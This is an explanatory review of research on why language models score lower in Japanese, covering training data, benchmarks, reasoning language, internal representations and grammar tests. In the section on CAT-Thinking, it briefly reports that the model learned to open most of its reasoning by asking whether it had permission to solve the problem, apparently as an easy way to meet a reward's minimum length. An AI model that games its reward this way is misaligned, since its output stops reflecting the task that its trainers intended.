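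Even an exact figure for the share of Japanese in training leaves out what kind of Japanese the model was trained on. About one in seven of the Japanese tokens in LLM-jp-4's first training phase came from patents. A model can learn a lot of vocabulary from patents, but very little about how to address a customer.

### What predicts a language's scores?

Uppadhyay and colleagues asked how much of the difference between languages they could predict without running a benchmark. They tested seven open models with about 3.5 billion to 122 billion parameters. They measured understanding in up to 63 languages with nine benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions about knowledge. They measured reasoning in up to 62 languages with six other benchmarks, which covered mathematics, reading and common sense.

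The new analysis first grouped the languages by the resource classes of Joshi and colleagues. Average scores on understanding rose from 43% in the poorest class tested to 68% in the richest, and on reasoning from 38% to 71%. It is unclear how the analysis classified Japanese. Joshi and colleagues put it in the top class, but an appendix to the analysis describes English as the only language in that class.

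Uppadhyay and colleagues also report that the seven models largely agree on which languages are hardest. This result needs rechecking, because their published significance levels fit a ranking of the seven models rather than of the languages.

Their main analysis treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + benchmark effect + language effect + model effect + noise.

The language effect is how far a language's scores lie above or below the average after allowing for the benchmark's difficulty and the model's strength. This effect was typically 7.8 percentage points in either direction on understanding and 8.8 on reasoning. These figures describe the spread across all the languages, not the gap between English and Japanese.

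The researchers then added features of each language to the analysis: its resource class, its script, its family, and its distance from English in grammar, sounds and geography. If these features predict the language effects well, little variation between languages remains. They measured this as

explained share = 1 − (remaining variance between languages ÷ original variance between languages),

where variance is the square of the typical deviation. On understanding, the typical deviation fell from 7.8 to 3.5 points. About a fifth of the variance remained, so the explained share was 79%. On reasoning the deviation fell from 8.8 to 2.1 points, and the explained share was 92%. The uncertainty is considerable, with 90% intervals of 57% to 93% for understanding and 73% to 99% for reasoning.

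These percentages probably overstate how well the features would predict the scores of a new language. One table in the paper lists 15 scripts and 17 language families for about 63 languages, so some of the groups are probably tiny. When a group contains only one language, the group label identifies that language, so the analysis will seem to explain its score whatever the real cause. Japanese, which has few relatives and an unusual script, could well be such a case. Uppadhyay and colleagues left their translation and summarisation tests out of the main analysis because of this same problem.

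A further check used a different kind of statistical model to predict each language's scores on a benchmark, with those scores left out of the data. The predictions were off by about 4 points on understanding and 7 on reasoning. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the data could still include that language's scores on other benchmarks.

#### Similarity to English

The strongest single predictor was how similar a model's internal representations of a language are to its representations of English. Only a later, fuller analysis included this predictor, so it did not contribute to the 79% and 92% figures.

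A language model converts the words in a sentence into long lists of numbers. Uppadhyay and colleagues gave each model the same sentences in English and in another language, and compared the numbers from the model's middle layer. Similarity is high when sentences whose numbers are close in English also have close numbers in the other language. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning.

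This correlation does not show that making a model's Japanese representations more like its English ones would improve its Japanese. Training on more Japanese could raise both the similarity and the scores. The apparent effect of resource class on reasoning shrank from 5.7 points to 3.7 in the fuller analysis, a hint that the effects of resource class and similarity overlap. Uppadhyay and colleagues agree that a causal claim would need controlled training experiments, which they did not run.

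The researchers did not have data on each language's share of the training text, so they used resource class instead. It is a poor substitute because a language has the same class for every model, so it cannot explain why one model is better at Japanese than another. Even in the fuller analysis, particular pairings of a model and a language still did better or worse than expected by about 5 points. Uppadhyay and colleagues think these differences almost certainly come from the training data, which is plausible, but they could not test it.

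The fuller analysis also includes the number of tokens a model uses per word, but this measure hardly works for Japanese because the researchers identified words by the spaces between them, and Japanese is normally written without spaces.

For someone choosing a model for Japanese, differences between models may matter more than the average penalty for a language. On understanding, models typically differed from the average by about 15 points, nearly twice the spread between languages.

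### Is Japanese simply harder?

If Japanese were inherently harder for a language model to learn, a gap would remain however much of it the model read. In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, a review covering languages in general, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) conclude that differences in difficulty mostly come from how developers build models. Gaps often shrink when researchers equalise tokenisation, encoding and the amount of text each model reads.

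Several of the points they cover apply to Japanese:

- **Encoding.** An English letter takes one byte, so if a developer allots each language the same number of bytes, languages with three-byte characters may get less actual content. Japanese makes up for some of this, because a single kanji can carry as much meaning as several letters.
- **Word forms.** An early study of 21 languages found that models did worse on languages whose words take many forms, as Japanese verbs do. This seemed to show that such languages are harder. Later work found a much weaker effect after controlling for tokenization and the amount of text.
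- **Word order.** The basic order of subject, verb and object does not reliably predict how well a model learns a language.
- **Case marking.** Languages that mark subjects and objects with endings tend to be harder to predict when the tokenizer breaks the endings up inconsistently. Tokenizers that respect the boundaries reduce the difference. Japanese particles do a similar job, so the same problem could arise there.

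Japanese grammar is therefore unlikely to be a large handicap in itself. But a gap can shrink without disappearing, and much of the research measures how well models predict text, not whether they understand it. Shani and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not fully cover how meaning depends on conversation and social setting, which includes omitted subjects and politeness. A sentence with no subject gives a model less direct evidence of who did what, so some of the difficulty in this area could come from Japanese itself.

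In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) tested word order more directly. English usually puts the verb before its object and a preposition before its noun. Japanese reverses both. Most languages consistently follow one of these two patterns. Xu and colleagues wrote a program that altered ordinary English and Japanese text to break the pattern in one respect at a time. In one altered version of English, "in the house" becomes "the house in", but the verb still comes before its object. They then trained models from scratch on the original and altered versions of each language.

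The models often learned the altered languages more slowly, although on some measures they eventually learned them about as well. Real Japanese is one of the consistent languages, so the result gives no reason to think that its verb-final order holds models back. The experiment does not show whether Japanese is harder than English, because it compares each language with altered versions of itself.

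The altered text also contains mistakes. People who checked samples of the Japanese found that 55% to 86% of the program's changes were correct, depending on which rule it was reversing. Xu and colleagues cannot rule out that these mistakes caused some of the slower learning.

### What happens when an English model reads more Japanese?

A better way to find out what Japanese text contributes is to train an existing model on more of it and see what changes. The first Swallow models started from Llama 2 and were trained on about 100 billion more tokens, most of them Japanese. Saito and colleagues estimate that this added about fifty times as much Japanese text as there was in Llama 2's original training data.

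Fujii and colleagues compared the Swallow models with the models they were built from. According to a summary by Saito and colleagues, the Swallow models were better at reading comprehension, common sense, mathematics, knowledge about Japan and translation from English into Japanese, but worse at summarising and at translating from Japanese into English. These results are from 2024 and concern models much weaker than today's, but they show that adding Japanese to the training data does not improve performance on every task that involves Japanese.

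One developer's choices could have produced this pattern, so Saito and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across the 35 models they tested, all released before 2025. The set included Llama and other mainly English models, multilingual models such as Qwen2, and 20 Japanese models. Fifteen of the Japanese models started from an English model, and five were trained from scratch. The researchers ran ten tests in Japanese and nine in English.

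On some tests, models that scored higher in English also tended to score higher in Japanese. The correlation between English and Japanese scores was 0.98 for programming, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.91 for exam questions. The Japanese versions of these tests are translations. A high correlation does not mean equal scores, since the correlation would be 1 even if every model scored exactly 10 points lower in Japanese.

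Saito and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which summarises many scores with a few. One component accounted for 65% of the variation and reflected performance on nearly all the tests, so they interpret it as general ability. Another accounted for 15% and mainly reflected translation from English into Japanese and two quizzes based on Japanese Wikipedia, which include questions on Japanese history, geography and society. On one of the quizzes, the models with the lowest and highest values on this Japanese component scored about 40 points apart.

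To see where these abilities came from, the researchers calculated a training budget for each language by multiplying each model's parameter count by the number of tokens it was trained on in that language. General ability correlated at 0.92 with the English budget. The Japanese component correlated at 0.78 with the Japanese budget but only 0.16 with the English one, so a model can be trained on a vast amount of English without learning much about Japan.

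The 0.78 correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 25 models, many of them closely related, and the researchers had to assume some of the Japanese shares. Much of it may simply reflect whether developers built a model for Japanese. But the results were similar when Saito and colleagues left out the 15 models that had started from an English one, so the method of adding Japanese is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

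Saito and colleagues conclude that there is no strong reason to use Japanese text to improve programming, arithmetic or exam knowledge. Japanese text may still help, however. The first Swallow models improved at mathematics, and in the earlier studies that Saito and colleagues reviewed, most of them on other languages, further training in the target language usually improved common sense as well. A possible explanation is that a weak model gains from almost any additional text in the language of the test, while a stronger one can reach the same score through English.

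None of the 19 tests isolates a particle, an omitted subject or a polite verb form. It is unclear whether skill with these features carries over from English, as arithmetic does, or mostly does not, like knowledge about Japan. The tests of comparatives and focus particles, discussed later, give more direct evidence.

### Training from scratch with more Japanese

The LLM-jp project began in May 2023, partly out of concern that Japanese culture would be overshadowed if models trained mainly on English became the global standard, according to *LLM-jp* (2024). In Saito and colleagues' comparison, early Japanese models trained from scratch scored lower than those that started from an English model, and were especially weak at arithmetic and programming. This was probably because they were small and trained on too little text overall. The LLM-jp model in that comparison was trained on 260 billion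 tokens, while LLM-jp-4 was trained on about forty times as many in pretraining alone.

Liu and colleagues compared LLM-jp-4 with its predecessor and with two open models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The table shows average percentage scores on the Japanese and English parts of the project's own test suite.

| Model | Japanese tasks | English tasks |
|---|---|---|
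| LLM-jp-3.1 | 30.7 | 35.4 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 59.0 | 63.4 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B | 60.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.8 | 71.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60.4 | 70.4 |

The English and Japanese parts contain different tasks, so the difference between a model's two scores does not measure its language gap. Comparing models is more informative. The larger LLM-jp-4 model scores 5 to 6 points below Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b in English but matches them in Japanese. It is therefore better at Japanese than its English score would suggest, as we would expect if a larger share of Japanese in training helps.

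LLM-jp-4's relative strength may have other causes. Liu and colleagues trained it on the training portions of some datasets and evaluated it on the test portions. This is normal practice, but it gave the model experience with those kinds of questions that the other models may not have had. The models also differ in many ways besides the share of Japanese in their training.

The results for conversation follow the same pattern, except for those of GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks in English and in Japanese translation, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. On a scale from 1 to 10, the larger LLM-jp-4 model scored 7.82 in Japanese and 7.86 in English, while gpt-oss-20b scored 7.33 and 7.85. GPT-5.4, which does not specialise in Japanese, scored 8.87 and 8.89. It judged its own answers, so its scores may be too high, though this would not obviously favour one language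 over the other. A strong enough general model can apparently do about equally well in both languages on translated tasks like these.

GPT-5.4 was also far ahead on 400 questions that people wrote in Japanese. It averaged 4.82 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for the larger LLM-jp-4 model and 3.16 for gpt-oss-20b. Both results suggest that general ability can substitute for a good deal of specialisation, at least when the score reflects an answer's overall quality. A judge that rates whole answers may overlook a wrong particle or an awkward honorific.

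Liu and colleagues also ran a small experiment during development that bears on whether still more Japanese would help. They took a partly pretrained 8B model and continued training it in eight versions, each with a different combination of five changes to the training text. Only adding a large collection of English mathematics clearly helped, and only on one of the two test suites. Adding Japanese–English translations or Japanese PDF documents made no clear difference.

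Eight fairly short runs could easily miss a small effect. Still, the result differs sharply from Swallow's. Llama 2 had trained on perhaps 2 billion tokens of Japanese, and training on about 100 billion more improved it a lot. The LLM-jp-4 model in this experiment had already trained on roughly 600 billion, and at that point the kind of text probably matters more than the amount.

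## When a model does worse in Japanese, does it misread the question or reason worse?

When a model gets a question wrong in Japanese, it may have misread the question, or it may have read it correctly and then made a mistake in its reasoning. Translating the question into English would help with the first problem but not the second. A small share of Japanese in training may make a model weaker in Japanese, but it doesn't explain which problem occurred on a particular question.

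In tests, small open models seem both to misread questions and to reason worse in Japanese, though misreading matters much less than it does in languages with little training text. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, science and programming, so it is only an indirect guide to how models handle particles or politeness.

### Three stages where a model can fail

Reasoning models usually work in English whatever the language of the question, so *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into three stages. The model first understands the question, which in practice means translating it into English. It then reasons in English and writes an answer in the language of the question.

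One of their examples is a Korean question about a candle that gets 2 centimetres shorter every hour. It asks how much shorter the candle will be after burning from 1 pm to 5 pm. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, took "every hour" to mean "every minute". It then multiplied 2 by 240 minutes and got 480 centimetres instead of 8. The multiplication was correct, so the model's mistake was in understanding the question.

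To measure how often a model misreads the question, Kang and colleagues began the model's reasoning with the test's own English version of the question, presented as the model's understanding of it. The model still sees the original question but no longer has to translate it. If accuracy rises, the model had probably been misreading some questions.

The researchers check the answering stage by taking the answer from the model's reasoning instead of its final reply. If this raises accuracy, the model had found right answers but reported them wrongly. The researchers have no similar way to correct the reasoning, so they attribute any remaining gap to it.

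### Dividing up the Japanese gap

Kang and colleagues tested several models on PolyMath, a set of mathematics problems in 18 languages. The table shows Qwen3-4B's percentage scores on PolyMath-Low, the easiest level, which consists of school-level word problems. Each score averages three runs on 125 problems.

| Condition | English | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 96.5 | 85.3 | 29.3 |
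| Answer taken from the reasoning | 96.0 | 85.1 | 31.7 |
| English question supplied | 95.2 | 91.5 | 88.0 |
| Both interventions | 95.2 | 91.2 | 90.1 |

The gap between English and Japanese is 96.5 − 85.3 = 11.2 points. The two interventions may overlap, so Kang and colleagues measure the effect of each one twice, once alone and once with the other already in place, and take the average. They count a negative average as zero. For Japanese, this gives:

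understanding = ½ × [(91.5 − 85.3) + (91.2 − 85.1)] = 6.15 points

answering = ½ × [(85.1 − 85.3) + (91.2 − 91.5)] = −0.25, counted as 0

reasoning = 11.2 − 6.15 − 0 = 5.05 points

Understanding therefore accounts for 55% of the Japanese gap and reasoning for the other 45%. The Swahili gap is 67.2 points, and understanding accounts for 58.55 of them, or 87%. Reasoning accounts for only 6.4 points, not much more than in Japanese. The two languages differ mainly in how often the model misreads the question.

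The figure for reasoning is a remainder, so it includes anything the interventions failed to fix. It may also be slightly too high. Supplying the English question lowered the English score from 96.5 to 95.2, perhaps because the model then saw the same text twice. Japanese with the same help is only 3.7 points behind this lower score.

The Japanese gap amounts to 14 of the 125 problems. A rough calculation that treats the problems as a random sample gives a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the gap is statistically significant. The split between understanding and reasoning is much less certain. Understanding accounts for about eight problems and reasoning for about six, so a change in one or two problems could reverse the order.

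The same calculation gives quite different results for the other models that Kang and colleagues tested on these problems.

| Model | English | Japanese | Gap | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 71.5 | 18.6 | 10.0 (54%) | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 85.3 | 11.2 | 6.15 (55%) | 5.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 86.1 | 10.2 | 4.9 (48%) | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 89.3 | 5.9 | 1.65 (28%) | 4.25 |
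| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0 | 86.1 | 9.9 | 1.1 (11%) | 8.8 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that failures of understanding cause most of the multilingual gap. Their overall figure gives more weight to languages with larger gaps, so Swahili counts for about six times as much as Japanese in the Qwen3-4B result. They acknowledge that failures of understanding explain less of the gap in high-resource languages. For Japanese, these failures explain about half the gap in the smaller Qwen models and little of it in gpt-oss-20b.

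Qwen3-4B scored only 3.8 points lower in Japanese than in English on each of the two harder levels, with 70.9 against 74.7 on the medium level and 50.1 against 53.9 on the high level. That gap is fewer than five problems and could easily be due to chance. On 257 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, science and engineering, the gap was 2 points. Harder mathematics problems also contain more formulas, which leaves less ordinary language to misread. Kang and colleagues calculate that natural language makes up 88% of the text on the low level, 46% on the medium level and 61% on the high level.

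### Translating only when the model seems confused

If a model misreads only some questions, translating all of them is wasteful. Kang and colleagues therefore propose Selective Translation. A small classifier uses the model's internal state at the end of its first attempt to predict whether the model misunderstood the question. If the classifier predicts a misunderstanding, GPT-4.1 translates the question into English, and the model tries again with the translation at the start of its reasoning.

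Across ten languages, this raised Qwen3-4B's average on PolyMath-Low from 81.1 to 88.0 while translating only 19% of the questions. Translating every question gave 89.4. Most of the improvement came from Swahili, which rose from 29.3 to 81.3.

The Japanese score rose only from 85.3 to 86.1, a gain equivalent to one problem. The classifier was much worse at finding misunderstandings in Japanese than in Swahili. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed misunderstandings and false alarms, was 40 out of 100 in Japanese and 82 in Swahili. For gpt-oss-20b, Selective Translation made no real difference in Japanese (86.1 before and 85.9 after).

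A better classifier would have helped only a little, since translating every Japanese question raised Qwen3-4B's score to just 87.5. Using the test's own English questions in the same place had raised it to 91.5. The four-point difference may be because GPT-4.1 mistranslated some questions, or because some of the Japanese questions were themselves wrong. Even a faithful translation would repeat an error in the Japanese that the original English didn't have.

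The questions themselves may well be at fault. The Japanese problems in PolyMath-Low come from MGSM, a translated set of grade-school problems. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found mistranslated and ambiguous questions in MGSM and faults in a common method of extracting the number from a model's answer. They corrected both and tested the models again.

| Model | Gap between English and Japanese, before | After |
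|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.4 | −0.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13.2 | 9.6 |

After the corrections, GPT-5 solved every Japanese problem and missed one in English, while the smaller models still did worse in Japanese. Kang and colleagues used a different method to extract answers, so these reductions can't be subtracted directly from their results. Still, some of the 6.15 points attributed to understanding probably reflect faulty questions rather than a model's poor Japanese. The remainder attributed to reasoning may also be too high, because a model that sees a faulty Japanese question beside a correct English one may follow the faulty one.

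### What reasoning in English can lose

Reasoning in English can also introduce errors. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) describes a Hindi problem about a man who sends two letters a week to each of three pen pals. When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, reasoned in English, it took this to mean two letters in total and got the wrong answer. When Saji and colleagues made it reason in Hindi, it kept the detail that each person gets two letters and solved the problem.

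They then asked GPT-4o-mini to check QwQ-32B's wrong answers on MGSM for details that the model had lost or mistranslated in its English reasoning. GPT-4o-mini found such errors in 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% of those in high-resource languages, which include Japanese. These percentages cover only wrong answers, and models make fewer mistakes in high-resource languages.

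The 30% figure is also uncertain. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini 77% of the time, but they checked only Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam. GPT-4o-mini looked for translation errors but did not establish whether the model being tested would have succeeded in the original language. Saji and colleagues found that models were generally more accurate when they reasoned in English, especially on difficult science questions.

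In *Beyond Input Understanding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning more directly. They kept the question in English and began the model's reasoning with a phrase in another language, so that it would continue in that language. On PolyMath's medium level, Qwen3-4B scored 53.6% when it reasoned in English. It averaged 44.5% across Japanese, French, Chinese, Russian and Korean, and 2% across Swahili and Telugu. Misreading a foreign-language question can't explain these losses, because the questions were in English. But the losses have little bearing on the gap that Kang and colleagues measured, because the models in that study reasoned mainly in English.

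### Training a model to reason in Japanese

Models may reason badly in Japanese because they have had little training in it. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) describes an attempt at the internet company CyberAgent to train a model, CAT-Thinking, that always reasons in Japanese. Japanese users could then read its reasoning without knowing English.

Jinnai started with the 8B Swallow model based on Qwen3-8B and first trained it on mathematics and programming solutions whose reasoning another model had translated into Japanese. Jinnai then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training favours those that earn more points. Answers earned separate points for using the right format, reasoning in Japanese and being correct. In a final, stricter stage, answers had to be both correct and in the right format.

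CAT-Thinking's reasoning always contained Japanese on all eight tests of mathematics, science and programming, even when the instructions were in English. Jinnai counted reasoning as Japanese if it had at least one hiragana character. That is a lenient criterion, but the published examples are fully in Japanese.

The same early training did not work on Qwen3-8B without Swallow's additional Japanese pretraining. After 15,000 steps of reinforcement learning, only 6 of 192 samples of its reasoning (3.1%) contained Japanese, the same number as after 4,000 steps. All six came from tasks that explicitly asked for Japanese output. The Swallow-based model, by contrast, switched to Japanese within a few hundred steps. Jinnai concludes that the Japanese pretraining was necessary. This is plausible, since a reward can only strengthen behaviour the model already sometimes produces. But the Swallow model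 had also received extra training in following instructions and reasoning, so Japanese text was not the only difference between the two models.

On most of the English tests, CAT-Thinking roughly matched models that reasoned in English, but it did worse on Japanese versions of the science and mathematics tests. Jinnai suspects this is because most of the training problems were in English, even though the reasoning was in Japanese. Reasoning in Japanese did not help with questions about Japanese culture either, as these percentage scores show.

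| Test | CAT-Thinking | Swallow | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements from everyday life in Japan | 86.7 | 88.3 | 70.8 |
| Moral judgements translated from English | 72.2 | 75.9 | 72.9 |
| Cultural bias (Jubaku) | 85.8 | 97.9 | 92.9 |

CAT-Thinking scored below Swallow on all three tests. Because it also did worse on the judgements translated from English, Jinnai thinks that training on mathematics and programming weakened its general social judgement. As a side effect, the training also led the model to begin about 85% of its reasoning samples by asking whether it had permission to solve the problem, apparently because this was an easy way to reach the minimum length that earned a reward. These results show that reasoning in Japanese does not automatically improve cultural judgement, but they are weak evidence that it does harm.

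#### A fairer comparison in five other languages

Isolating the effect of the reasoning language requires two models with otherwise similar training. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, did this for French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. For each language, they trained two copies of the Qwen3 8B base model on about 10 billion tokens. Both learned from the same questions and answers in that language, but one learned to reason in that language and the other in English.

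They also gave English versions of the test questions to the copies that reasoned in their own language. The reasoning language stayed the same, so this measured the loss from reading the question in the other language. The table shows both losses in percentage points, averaged over tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming.

| Language | Loss from reasoning in the language | Loss from questions in the language |
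|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| French | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| German | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Swahili | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Reasoning in another language lowered scores much less than in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that lack of practice causes much of the usual loss. The losses were largest on competition mathematics, at 5 to 7 points for the four high-resource languages and 12 for Swahili. The training material was machine-translated from English, and better material might reduce the losses further.

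This study did not include Japanese. Chinese is probably the best guide because it is a high-resource language that is far from English and doesn't use an alphabet, but its grammar is very different from Japanese grammar. If the results for Japanese are similar, a model with enough training should lose only a few points by reasoning in Japanese.

Lasbordes and colleagues then tried to remove the remaining loss without more training. The model processes text through 36 layers in sequence. Training in different languages had changed the middle layers similarly but the first and last layers differently, so they replaced ten middle layers of the French-reasoning model with those of a model trained in English. The resulting model still reasoned in French, and the replacement closed 89% of the gap with the English-reasoning copy.

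This "Layer Swap" removed 83% of the gap in German, 60% in Swahili and all of it in Spanish. In Chinese, the full swap made about 60% of the reasoning switch to English, so the researchers had to replace fewer layers, and the swap removed only 27% of the gap. A similar swap might therefore work less well in Japanese than in French or German.

### Which language do the middle layers use?

Even a model that writes only Japanese may rely on English internally. Researchers investigate this with the logit lens. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, and a final step turns the last layer's list into a probability for every token. The logit lens applies this final step to earlier layers, which shows which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

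In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used it on the 13B versions of Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp. They asked the models to translate 166 words in four languages into Japanese, repeat them, or fill them in where they were missing from a definition. In Llama 2, the English word appeared in the middle layers before the Japanese one. Swallow's middle layers showed a mixture of English and Japanese. The middle layers of LLM-jp, which was trained on equal amounts of the two languages, showed mostly Japanese.

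In one example, the researchers asked in Japanese which month the Japanese school year starts (April). Llama 2's middle layers favoured September, when American schools typically start, and April appeared only in later layers. "Nine" (September) appeared in only one of Swallow's layers and in none of LLM-jp's. The example shows how working through English could bring in a fact about the wrong country, although Llama 2's later layers corrected it.

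The logit lens has several weaknesses:

- It always shows some word, even if the numbers in a middle layer don't represent a word. An English word there may only be the nearest available label for a concept that several languages share.
- Many Japanese characters take several tokens in Llama 2, and the method multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens. This may make Japanese words look less likely than equivalent English ones.
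- Japanese and Chinese share many characters. Zhong and colleagues chose words whose written forms differ in the two languages, but Jinnai, who used the method on CAT-Thinking, could only distinguish English from non-English tokens.
- Seeing an English word does not establish that the model used it to reach its answer.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) tried to address the last weakness by changing the numbers in the middle layers. They used sentences in English and other languages to calculate adjustments that push a model towards a topic, such as animals. When the model was writing in French, German, Dutch or Chinese, adjustments calculated from English sentences generally worked better than those calculated from sentences in that language. This is stronger evidence that the English-like representations affect the output, but the study did not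 include Japanese.

Schut and colleagues also found that nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while in two of the four models, words such as prepositions and articles seldom did. Japanese particles have some of the same functions as prepositions, so they may not pass through English either, but none of these studies tested them.

An English-like middle stage doesn't necessarily hurt a model's performance. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tests models, including LLM-jp-3, with distracting prompts and concludes that models don't necessarily have to work in their preferred internal language to remain consistent. The logit lens shows how a model might arrive at a Japanese answer, but it can't show how much of an accuracy gap that process causes.

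### When Japanese costs little or nothing

On some difficult tasks, the language of the question makes almost no difference on average. Jinnai also created *JOR-Bench*, a set of 1,319 planning and optimisation problems translated from English. In a typical problem, the model must work out how many full-time and part-time workers a firm should schedule to finish a project within its budget. The model writes a program to do this, and its score depends on the number the program produces.

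Across seven models and five groups of problems, accuracy in Japanese was about 0.3 percentage points lower than in English. Of the 35 comparisons, 28 showed no statistically significant difference. Accuracy was significantly higher in English in four and in Japanese in three.

The average makes the models' performance in the two languages look more similar than it is. Nemotron, a Japanese-specialised model from Nvidia, scored below 10% on every group in both languages, so it had little room to do worse in Japanese. Swallow 32B did slightly better in Japanese on the hardest group, but it often solved different problems in each language. It solved 19% in both, 30% only in Japanese and 23% only in English. Some of this variation might also appear if the model attempted the same problems twice in English.

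The significant losses include a kind of error that barely affected the mathematics scores. In one problem, rescuers have to take at least 300 ducks to shore by boat and canoe in as little time as possible. CAT-Thinking correctly worked out that they needed 12 boat trips and 23 canoe trips, but its answer counted as wrong because the expected answer was the total time, 1,160 minutes.

The Japanese question ends by asking how many times to use each vessel, and CAT-Thinking gave those numbers. But the general instructions asked for the value of the quantity being minimised, which was the time. Jinnai thinks the English wording points more strongly to the time. On the group of problems that includes this one, CAT-Thinking gave 37 wrong answers out of 245 in English and 56 in Japanese. Qwen3-32B showed a similar increase. However, gpt-oss-120b often made the same mistake in both languages, so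 Japanese is not the only cause.

Formatting errors also lowered scores. On one group of problems, Swallow 8B failed to provide a properly marked block of code 38% of the time in English and 47% of the time in Japanese. In cases like these, a model may score lower in Japanese because of how it presents its answer, even when it understood the question and could solve the problem.

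## Do models know the rules of Japanese grammar?

Tests of Japanese grammar use short sentences in which a single particle or ending determines who did what, or whether the sentence is grammatical. To solve a mathematics problem in Japanese, by contrast, a model only has to find the quantities and work out what to calculate. Small models from 2021 to 2023 did badly on many of the grammar tests. Few results exist for the leading models of 2026, partly because one common scoring method requires the probability of every token in a sentence, which the makers of closed models often do not provide.

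### Who did what to whom?

Japanese speakers can put the object before the subject without changing who did what, but swapping the particles *ga* and *o* reverses the roles. Yanaka and Mineshima built a stress test on this contrast from JSICK, their set of translated inference problems. A program rewrote the premises and left the hypotheses alone. For the hypothesis *Onnanoko-ga josei-o mite-iru* ("A girl is looking at a woman"), it produced these versions of one premise:

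| Version | Premise | Translation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *Chiisana onnanoko-ga josei-o mite-iru.* | A little girl is looking at a woman. | *entailment* |
| New word order | *Josei-o chiisana onnanoko-ga mite-iru.* | A little girl is looking at a woman. | *entailment* |
| Swapped particles | *Chiisana onnanoko-o josei-ga mite-iru.* | A woman is looking at a little girl. | *neutral* |

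In another version, the program deleted both particles. The test also covers *ga* paired with *ni* (roughly "to") and with *de* ("at" or "with"). Yanaka and Mineshima ran it on seven small BERT-type models, which need training on solved examples before they can do the task. They counted how often each model gave the same answer as it had for the original premise. The table shows the percentages for two of the models and for native speakers, who judged 900 of the rewritten pairs and also said whether each pair was natural Japanese.

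| Change | Japanese RoBERTa | Multilingual BERT | People | Pairs that people found natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word order | 98.9 | 98.4 | 93.3 | 97.3 |
| Swapped particles | 99.0 | 99.4 | 66.7 | 23.0 |
| Deleted particles | 98.3 | 97.2 | 85.3 | 6.0 |

The models' answers hardly changed however the particles were changed, whereas people changed a third of their answers after a swap. Even a perfect reader would keep most answers, because about 62% of JSICK's pairs are *neutral* to begin with and most of those stay neutral after a swap. The pairs originally labelled *entailment* are more informative, because their answers usually should change. When *ga* and *o* were swapped in these pairs, Japanese RoBERTa gave the same answer 98.6% of the time and multilingual BERT 99.2%.

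The low naturalness figures are a weakness of the test. Swapping *ga* and *de* in a sentence about a man sleeping in a park makes it say that the park is sleeping in the man, and a reader may assume this is a mistake and answer as before. The intended label for sentences with deleted particles is also doubtful. Yanaka and Mineshima expected *neutral*, but they note that Japanese speakers sometimes drop particles and can fill in missing ones, which is probably why people kept 85% of their answers.

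Yanaka and Mineshima then added 900 rewritten pairs to the training data of Japanese RoBERTa. With this added data, the share of answers that didn't change after a particle swap fell from 99% to 69%, while the share that didn't change after a change of word order stayed at 98%. A small model can therefore learn to respond to particles. But the added pairs with swapped particles had random labels, which could teach the model that particles matter but not what they mean.

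#### JaNLI

Yanaka and Mineshima designed a separate test, JaNLI, to catch models that rely on the lexical overlap heuristic. The hypothesis in each problem reuses words from the premise, but it follows from the premise only half the time. In one problem where the right answer is *no*, the premise means "The child chased the running cat" in Japanese, and the hypothesis is its opening words, *Kodomo-ga hashitte-iru* ("The child is running"). The set contains 14,400 problems, 100 from each of 144 templates, and covers swapped particles, passives, negation and words such as "perhaps".

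They trained a Japanese BERT model and a multilingual one on either JSICK or the machine-translated JSNLI, which has about a hundred times as many training pairs. They then repeated the training with 700 JaNLI problems added. The table shows percent accuracy on JaNLI.

| Model | Trained on | Without JaNLI problems | With 700 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese BERT | JSICK | 51.3 | 89.3 |
| Japanese BERT | JSNLI | 50.4 | 72.3 |
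| Multilingual BERT | JSICK | 50.2 | 56.9 |
| Multilingual BERT | JSNLI | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| People | | 94.0 | |

Without the added problems, every model scored about 50%, the same as always answering *yes*. The models trained on JSNLI almost always answered *yes*. Japanese BERT trained on JSICK did so slightly less consistently, but when swapping particles made *no* the right answer, it was right only 0.2% of the time. The multilingual model trained on JSICK gave very different answers from one training run to the next.

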